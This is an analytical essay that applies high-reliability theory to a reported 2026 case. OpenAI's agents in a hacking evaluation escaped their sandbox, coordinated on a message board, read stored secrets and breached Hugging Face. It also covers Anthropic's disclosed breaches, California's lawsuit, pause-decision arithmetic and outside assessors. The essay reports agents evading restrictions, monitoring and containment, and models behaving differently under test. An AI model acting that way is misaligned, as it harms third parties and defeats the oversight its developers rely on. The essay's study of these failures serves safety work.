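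On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up unusual traffic on the internal network, and the on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym. They recognised the message board and saw that agents were using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. They then advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not say whether the staff could have stopped the run themselves, or who received their advice.

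It gives no reason for the advice either. The alert may have looked like a known kind of problem. Agents in ExploitGym are asked to break into software, so the test should produce activity that resembles a break-in. The staff were right about where the activity came from, but that did not show whether the agents were still inside the test. Reluctance to simplify would have meant asking why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board.

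The staff may also have been overloaded. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures said the company often ran many evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An unnamed employee told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". This sounds like how NASA came to treat foam strikes, as a repair job after each flight. But one anonymous remark is weak evidence of what most staff thought.

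### The repair of 5 and 6 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service crashed it. The next day a monitoring alert brought in the incident responders, who found signs that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. As a response to a break-in, their work was quick and competent. They took the service offline that day, preserved the evidence, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. They also told the software's supplier about the flaw.

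The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI writes that the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". But its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's account describes no handover, like those wildfire commanders give, between the people who handled the June alert and those who handled the July crash.

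Testing resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

The responders had repaired the component that failed, but this was not enough, because the agents kept looking for ways round their restrictions and told each other what they found. Closing one route left them free to look for another. To see this, somebody had to connect the crash with the message board. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety applies here, since the responders restored a broken part to working order without asking how it and the agents would affect each other.

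The same division of knowledge contributed to the shootdown over Iraq, where the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters and the fighter pilots did not. At OpenAI, the team in May knew about the escapes, the on-call staff knew about the board, and the July responders knew how much control the intruder had gained. Each group could reasonably have thought the problem it knew about was manageable.

### From detection to disclosure

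The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face the next day as customers worried about OpenAI's data. They took the news to be about an attack on a supplier and did not connect it to OpenAI's tests.

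The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the theft. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July and said a board committee would oversee a review.

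Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI now says it is building tools to let responders halt evaluations "quickly and conclusively". This suggests that in July, unlike a sailor on a carrier's deck, even people with the authority to stop a test had no fast way to do it.

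OpenAI could stop when it recognised a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because its users had seen new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. Misbehaviour may simply be easier to recognise in ordinary work than in a test of hacking.

### Expertise that nobody had put together

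Deferring to expertise would have been hard here because it was not obvious whose expertise applied. A security engineer could judge the unusual network traffic, but a specialist in alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend, would probably have been quicker to understand why it mattered that agents had started sharing discoveries. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may require several kinds of specialist. It does not say whether the on-call staff consulted anyone outside their own field on 27 June.

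The training and testing records contained more evidence. OpenAI later found that the main model had probed the systems around it more and more often during one training run, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its developers had said that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that was given an impossible task and not told to give up had a strong incentive to cheat.

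*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the growing misbehaviour in training "was not that hidden". This is fair if it means that anyone who looked would have found it. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". But OpenAI did not run those monitors on these evaluations, and it measured the trend in training only afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

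The alert on 27 June stands out for the same reason. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the hacking tests produced and how many were harmless, which OpenAI has not published. It would also help to know what stopping the run would have disrupted. If it would mainly have wasted some computing time and caused a delay, stopping would have been like an unnecessary wave-off on a carrier, and a weak suspicion would have justified it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a post published the same day that they "should have".

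Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that rank played any part. It mentions nobody who objected and was overruled, as the engineers at Morton Thiokol were, or who wrote an angry email and didn't send it. But a company is unlikely to include such a person in a report on its own incident. Executives had reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warning about weak security, but no public evidence shows that the same pressure affected the advice on 27 June or the decision to resume on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

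### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The incidents dated back to April. One of the models had published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems.

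OpenAI disclosed its role eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Anthropic announced its own breaches nine days later, at least three months after the earliest of them. Anthropic's staff may have known about the breaches for some time, or they may have found them only when OpenAI's incident gave them a reason to look. A fair comparison of the two companies depends on which is true. Both companies had wrongly assumed that their tests could not reach the outside world, which makes it less likely that the whole explanation is a few people at OpenAI misreading an alert.

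### New rules for stopping, and a second test of them

In August OpenAI announced clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also extended its automated monitoring to training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

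On 27 June, the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it, much as Columbia's managers refused to ask for pictures unless engineers could show a need. Under the new 30-minute rule, a run with a serious alert stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, so a responder who is unsure no longer has to make a case for stopping.

In October, OpenAI described an experiment that replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring in place. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But by OpenAI's own chronology, agents had reached an outside website more than three days before they first took data from Hugging Face, so the replay's timings seem to start from a later escape.

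The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail and used what it learned to improve how well its monitors found this kind of behaviour, at least in its review of past records. The next incident may look different. The replay could also show only when an alert would have gone out, and an earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. OpenAI did get an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and its staff traced it to the right test.

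September was a better test because nobody knew the outcome in advance. During a training run, a model used a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. By OpenAI's account, as Business Today reports it, the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That was much faster than in July, when eleven days passed between the first escape after the repairs and the alert that led to the discovery.

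In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general gives a less flattering account of what appears to be the same incident. He alleges that an agent escaped on 20 September and used an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes. But he says the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Both accounts could be true if a person began reading the alert after 18 minutes but took much longer to act on it. If so, and if OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe, the responders took about four times as long as the August rule allowed. The monitoring would have worked well, and the delay would have come from the decision to stop, as it did in June.

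Soon afterwards, by 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In July it had restarted its hacking tests two days after opening a security incident.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face, while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. He argues that the company created a public nuisance and broke the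 state's unfair competition law. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and impose financial penalties. No court has ruled on these claims.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks. As with a hospital's count of near misses, a high number may mean that escapes are alarmingly common or that staff have become better at finding and recording them. If the figures are right, the gap between 80 and 27 is harder to excuse, because other developers could have learned from the incidents OpenAI kept to itself.

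OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to pick on OpenAI for a problem all the major AI developers have found. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support his claim about other developers. They do not answer the allegation that OpenAI's staff had signs of trouble weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's technical report largely confirms that allegation.

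OpenAI's published account contains too little to establish whether a culture of haste explains what the staff did with those signs. Investigators learned about Rodney Rocha's unsent email because they could read NASA's records. A trial might provide similar evidence about OpenAI, since a court could order the company to produce whatever its staff wrote to one another on 27 June and 5 July.

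## What AI developers are urged to copy, and what they have adopted

Years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some writers on AI safety were urging developers to learn from high-reliability organisations. Most argued by analogy from reactors, aircraft and space shuttles. By late 2026 the largest developers had adopted some measures of the kind these writers wanted, including clearer rules for stopping a test and outside assessors with access to internal systems. Most of these measures were only weeks or months old, and outsiders had checked few of them.

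### The proposals

In an early proposal, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that when people use AI for dangerous work, they and the AI system must function together as an HRO. He drew three lessons. Engineers should build AI systems that support the five processes, for example by combining several different models so that a mistake in one does less harm. Nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. AI systems should monitor the human team for signs of overconfidence or complacency, and be able to halt operations when they detect them.

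Dietterich's example for the second lesson was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people wanted for arrest, but they had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alerts were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this if officers checked every match carefully. But an officer has no time to check if his body camera raises the alarm while he faces somebody he believes to be armed. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one organisation and dangerous in another. Dietterich's paper is a short note that tests none of the three lessons. The third also raises a new problem, because somebody would have to check the AI system's judgement of its human colleagues.

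*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) used high-reliability theory alongside Perrow's. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which discusses organisations at length, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued that accidents happen even without competition, as at Chernobyl, and that people understand AI far less well than nuclear technology. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers training a model to write helpful, uplifting text accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. This rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, and because nobody stopped the run, the model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.

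Raymond Arnold urged AI companies to learn from high-reliability organisations in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022 and 2023. He argued that a cautious plan for developing AI is little use unless the company can make itself stop, and he cited Genesis, the Iowa hospital group, which had needed years to change. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that developers might have to provide evidence of a good safety culture, or score well enough in an independent assessment of it.

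*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) agrees that AI developers have much to learn from older disasters, but warns against treating culture as something a company can install. Training can help a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but whether the objection holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss now to avoid a larger one later. The paper also cites experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent was not sincere. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

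In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies. They draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to identify four conditions that let standards slip: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, poor communication between parts of an organisation, and overseers who lose their independence. They find all four in AI development. For instance, each model a company releases without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

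Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters, so their cases show how standards can slip but not how often this ends in an accident. They also concede that the evidence from AI companies, such as repeated changes to safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning from experience. They suggest checking whether the changes follow new findings about safety, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to slipping standards. Researchers can do this without waiting for a disaster, because the companies publish their revised policies.

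David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 about leaving the company. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he described a "broken" culture in which the company moved from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted developers to have the layers of protection and slow planning found at nuclear plants and busy airports. His account of OpenAI is first-hand, but it is one former employee's judgement, and his remedy depends on an analogy with those industries. The nuclear plant that prompted Perrow's theory also had several layers of protection.

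### The five processes on a training run

A large training run can last for weeks and use thousands of processors, and the model may be able to run programs while it learns. The table shows how a team in charge of such a run could put the five processes into practice. It also gives a way each practice could turn into a ceremony, because that is Kroll and colleagues' main worry.

| Process | What the team could do | How it could become a ceremony |
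|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Record every time the model does something it should not have been able to do, even if no harm follows, and find out how it did it | Staff file reports that nobody reads |
| Reluctance to simplify | Before closing an alert as normal, write down another explanation and what would rule it out | Staff copy the same sentence from the last alert |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have a few people read samples of what the model is doing, and hand over unresolved alerts at each change of shift | The group watches a screen of averages |
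| Commitment to resilience | Practise stopping the run, cancelling its passwords and restarting from a saved copy | The exercise always happens on a quiet afternoon, with notice |
| Deference to expertise | List who understands each kind of problem and can be reached at night | The list contains only heads of department |

Dietterich adds that HROs spread news of an anomaly throughout the organisation instead of sending it up a fixed path, in the hope that somebody will recognise it. This might have helped OpenAI before the July attack, when teams each held part of the evidence. But if everyone receives every alert, people will soon stop reading them, so somebody still has to choose which ones to pass on.

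Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of such practices at an AI developer. The hospital studies suggest that staff might report more problems long before anyone could show that harm had fallen.

### An odd alert at night

Suppose an on-call engineer sees a log entry at two in the morning showing that a model in training has contacted an outside address its training doesn't require. The log may be faulty, the contact may be a routine software update, or the model may have gained access to the internet. The engineer can let the run continue or pause it until morning.

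A pause costs an amount *c*, mostly in idle computers and lost time. If the model is doing something dangerous and nobody stops it, the harm will cost *L*. When the probability of this is *p*, letting the run continue has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Pausing costs *c* whatever the cause turns out to be. Pausing is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c* / *L*.

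In an invented example, a night's pause costs $200,000 and the harm would cost $20 million. The threshold for pausing is then a 1 per cent chance of harm. An engineer who thinks the chance is 3 per cent should pause, because continuing has an expected cost of $600,000, even though the alert is probably false. This assumes that the pause would prevent the harm. If it would do so only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 per cent.

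False alarms matter because the team will face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the system produces 200 such alerts a year, of which 5, or 2.5 per cent, are real. Pausing for every alert would be worthwhile. If there were 1,000 alerts and only 5 were real, pausing every time would cost $200 million to prevent $100 million of harm. The team would do better to ignore them all, and better still to find someone who can tell which are real.

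The next table compares five rules for the year with 200 alerts, again using invented figures. Under the rank-based rule, the engineer has to ask a senior manager, who wants strong evidence before holding up the work. The manager stops the run for 10 alerts, 2 of them real. Under the expertise-based rule, the engineer asks whoever knows most about that kind of alert. The specialist stops the run for 40 alerts, 4 of them real.

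| Rule | Cost of pauses | Cost of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Pause until morning for every alert | $40m | $0 | $40m |
| Ask the senior manager | $2m | $60m | $62m |
| Ask the specialist | $8m | $20m | $28m |
| Pause for half an hour ($10,000), then ask the specialist | $10m | $20m | $30m |

The specialist does better than the manager only because the example assumes that she recognises trouble more often. At the trauma centre in Baltimore, where the senior surgeon is usually the specialist, the two rules would often lead to the same decision. The specialist also causes four times as many pauses, so a manager who counts only interruptions would think she was the worse judge.

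The last rule looks slightly worse than asking the specialist, but the table leaves out any damage done while the engineer tries to wake her. If just one of the real problems a year did its damage during that time, asking without pausing would cost $48 million, while pausing first would still cost $30 million. A developer therefore has to decide both who answers and what happens in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets a run continue while responders investigate a severe alert. Pausing at once would be safer if pausing cost little. Saving copies of the model frequently lowers that cost because less work is lost at each stop.

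The hardest number to agree on is *L*. The company pays for the pause, while other people may suffer most of the harm, as Hugging Face did. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the $20 million, its own threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and it will let runs continue that it ought to stop. At the other extreme, someone who fears a trillion-dollar catastrophe gets a threshold of 0.00002 per cent. No engineer can judge whether an alert is above or below that, and the formula would justify pausing for almost anything. Managers are better placed than a tired engineer to settle these questions, and they can do so in advance, so that the engineer has to judge only how odd the alert is.

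### Whether the theory carries over

The most obvious difference between an AI company and an aircraft carrier is that the company can lose customers to a rival if it spends more time on training. Barkett and colleagues think that competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, has forced people who urge caution to prove their case, as NASA's engineers had to. But airlines compete fiercely too, and flying is very safe. Kroll and colleagues reply that aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and finance changed when companies understood that their survival depended on safety. They think a company can commit itself to safety where that serves its long-term interests, but that outside forces such as regulation have to compel it where safety conflicts with its interests. Airlines fit this view, since American regulators eventually made crew resource management compulsory.

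The technology also changes much faster than a carrier's. The Navy changed its procedures slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year. Kroll and colleagues answer with the example of large internet services, which change constantly yet rarely fail for long. The engineers who run these services often use an "error budget". A service with a promised availability of 99.9 per cent can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up that time, the engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately awkward and leads to a review.

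This is a good answer to the claim that fast-changing software cannot be reliable, and it shows that technology companies will accept delays they have agreed to in advance. It is less convincing as a model for AI safety. A website outage is obvious, but a developer may not notice that a model has learned to get round its restrictions. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that an error budget allows some failure, which makes sense for outages but not for a catastrophe.

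AI developers have few serious accidents to learn from, whereas the Navy had decades of them recorded in its flying rules. According to high-reliability theory, developers should study near misses instead, but California says OpenAI has kept private most of the losses of control that occurred in its testing. Barkett and colleagues recommend a reporting system like the one used in American aviation, which is anonymous and blame-free and is used to find recurring problems.

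The objection that nobody yet has the necessary expertise is harder to answer. Sailors on a carrier knew what a correct landing sounded like, so they could react to one that sounded wrong. Barkett and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an odd result from an AI system is a warning or normal behaviour. A company could keep the same kind of record of its engineers' judgements as of its testers'. Until it has done so for some time, deferring to expertise may mean deferring to whoever sounds most certain.

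Unlike an arresting cable, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Robinson raises this possibility, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models may change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. A test that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Preoccupation with failure would still be the right attitude, but a team can only follow up the small signs of trouble it sees.

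Finally, agents can act faster than people can respond. In July, agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets between an alert and the first attempt to stop them. The US Navy has faced a similar problem with Aegis, an automated system for defending ships. Dietterich cites a report by the writer Paul Scharre that the Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Dietterich gives no figures on whether the practices made Aegis safer.

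For the fastest dangers, software has to stop the run first, and people can decide later whether to restart it. People would still set the limits and investigate each stop, among other things. But if the monitoring software is a language model much like the one it monitors, both may make the same mistake. That would be a common-mode failure like the one Sagan feared at Thule, which is a reason to follow Dietterich's advice to use different kinds of model.

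### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing assessors inside AI companies as a first step towards slowing the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes earlier arrangements, in which outsiders checked claims about what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. An assessor inside a company might also learn how its staff handle bad news.

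On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, the organisation that had studied the Hugging Face attack, company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

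METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove details in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Only METR has this level of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish.

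Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank, for example, does not choose its regulator. NDTV notes that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. METR might hesitate to publish findings that could lose it access, although its record offers some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence.

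OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, as well as discussions with the researchers responsible. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups can read Slack, where employees talk to each other, and only two seem free to speak to staff.

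Apollo's six researchers may speak only to people OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

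Some of these limits have ordinary reasons, since employees can be mistaken and companies have secrets to protect. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. It also agreed not to withhold evidence from Apollo just because it is unflattering. But an assessor who wants to know whether staff feel able to raise concerns most needs to speak to people managers did not choose. At NASA, an assessor would probably have learned of Rodney Rocha's unsent email only through a private conversation or access to messages.

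Recent dismissals at OpenAI, whether or not they were justified, may also make other staff more careful about what they tell outsiders. Thezvi reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new conditions.

The four assessments mostly examine models and the tests for them. Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest current reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. This work is useful, but thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Outsiders will therefore not learn from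 the assessments how quickly staff act on an alert.

### Changes inside the companies

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denies this. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin first repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial and acknowledged that she should have asked the company beforehand. OpenAI gave the same denial to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), saying that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

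Both sides agree that senior people in different teams now lead different parts of the work. This could bring the specialists closer to the models they assess. It could also make it harder to connect separate warnings, which was OpenAI's difficulty in July, so a lot depends on how well Jain's office combines those warnings. Earlier that month, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the previous head. The Columbia investigators wanted to separate the people who set safety requirements from those responsible for the schedule. The change would go against that advice if the new executive is also responsible for launch dates, which Chen's report does not establish.

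The pause OpenAI announced in September and its cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of changed behaviour than a new organisation chart, because the company lost time and money on them. But OpenAI itself decides when to pause and resume, and it also announced the new rules for stopping a run. The only outside account of how those rules worked in September comes from a state that is suing the company.

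Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. By October, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Some of these habits are also part of a formal commitment in Europe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assigning clear responsibility for serious risks and promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, protecting them from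 retaliation, and surveying them anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns.

| Measure | Announced | Done by late November 2026 | Independently checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside Anthropic | September | Six METR staff at work | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | September, with employee-like access | Agreements with four groups, with less access | Reports still to come |
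| OpenAI's stopping rules | August | Pauses, by OpenAI's account | Disputed in court |
| OpenAI's Preparedness work | Company denies disbanding the team | Separate leaders for separate risks | No |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Regular reports | Published in February and August | Partly, by METR and SecureBio |
| Risk culture under the EU code | Both companies signed in 2025 | Hard to see from outside | No public assessment |

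The surveys in the EU code could become the most useful of these measures for testing the theory. Vogus and Sutcliffe needed a similar questionnaire before they could compare hospital units. If several AI developers asked their teams the same questions every year and let an outside body compare the answers with later incidents, researchers could see whether teams that speak up more also lose control of their models less often. Outside researchers could not learn this from surveys that each company ran separately and kept private.
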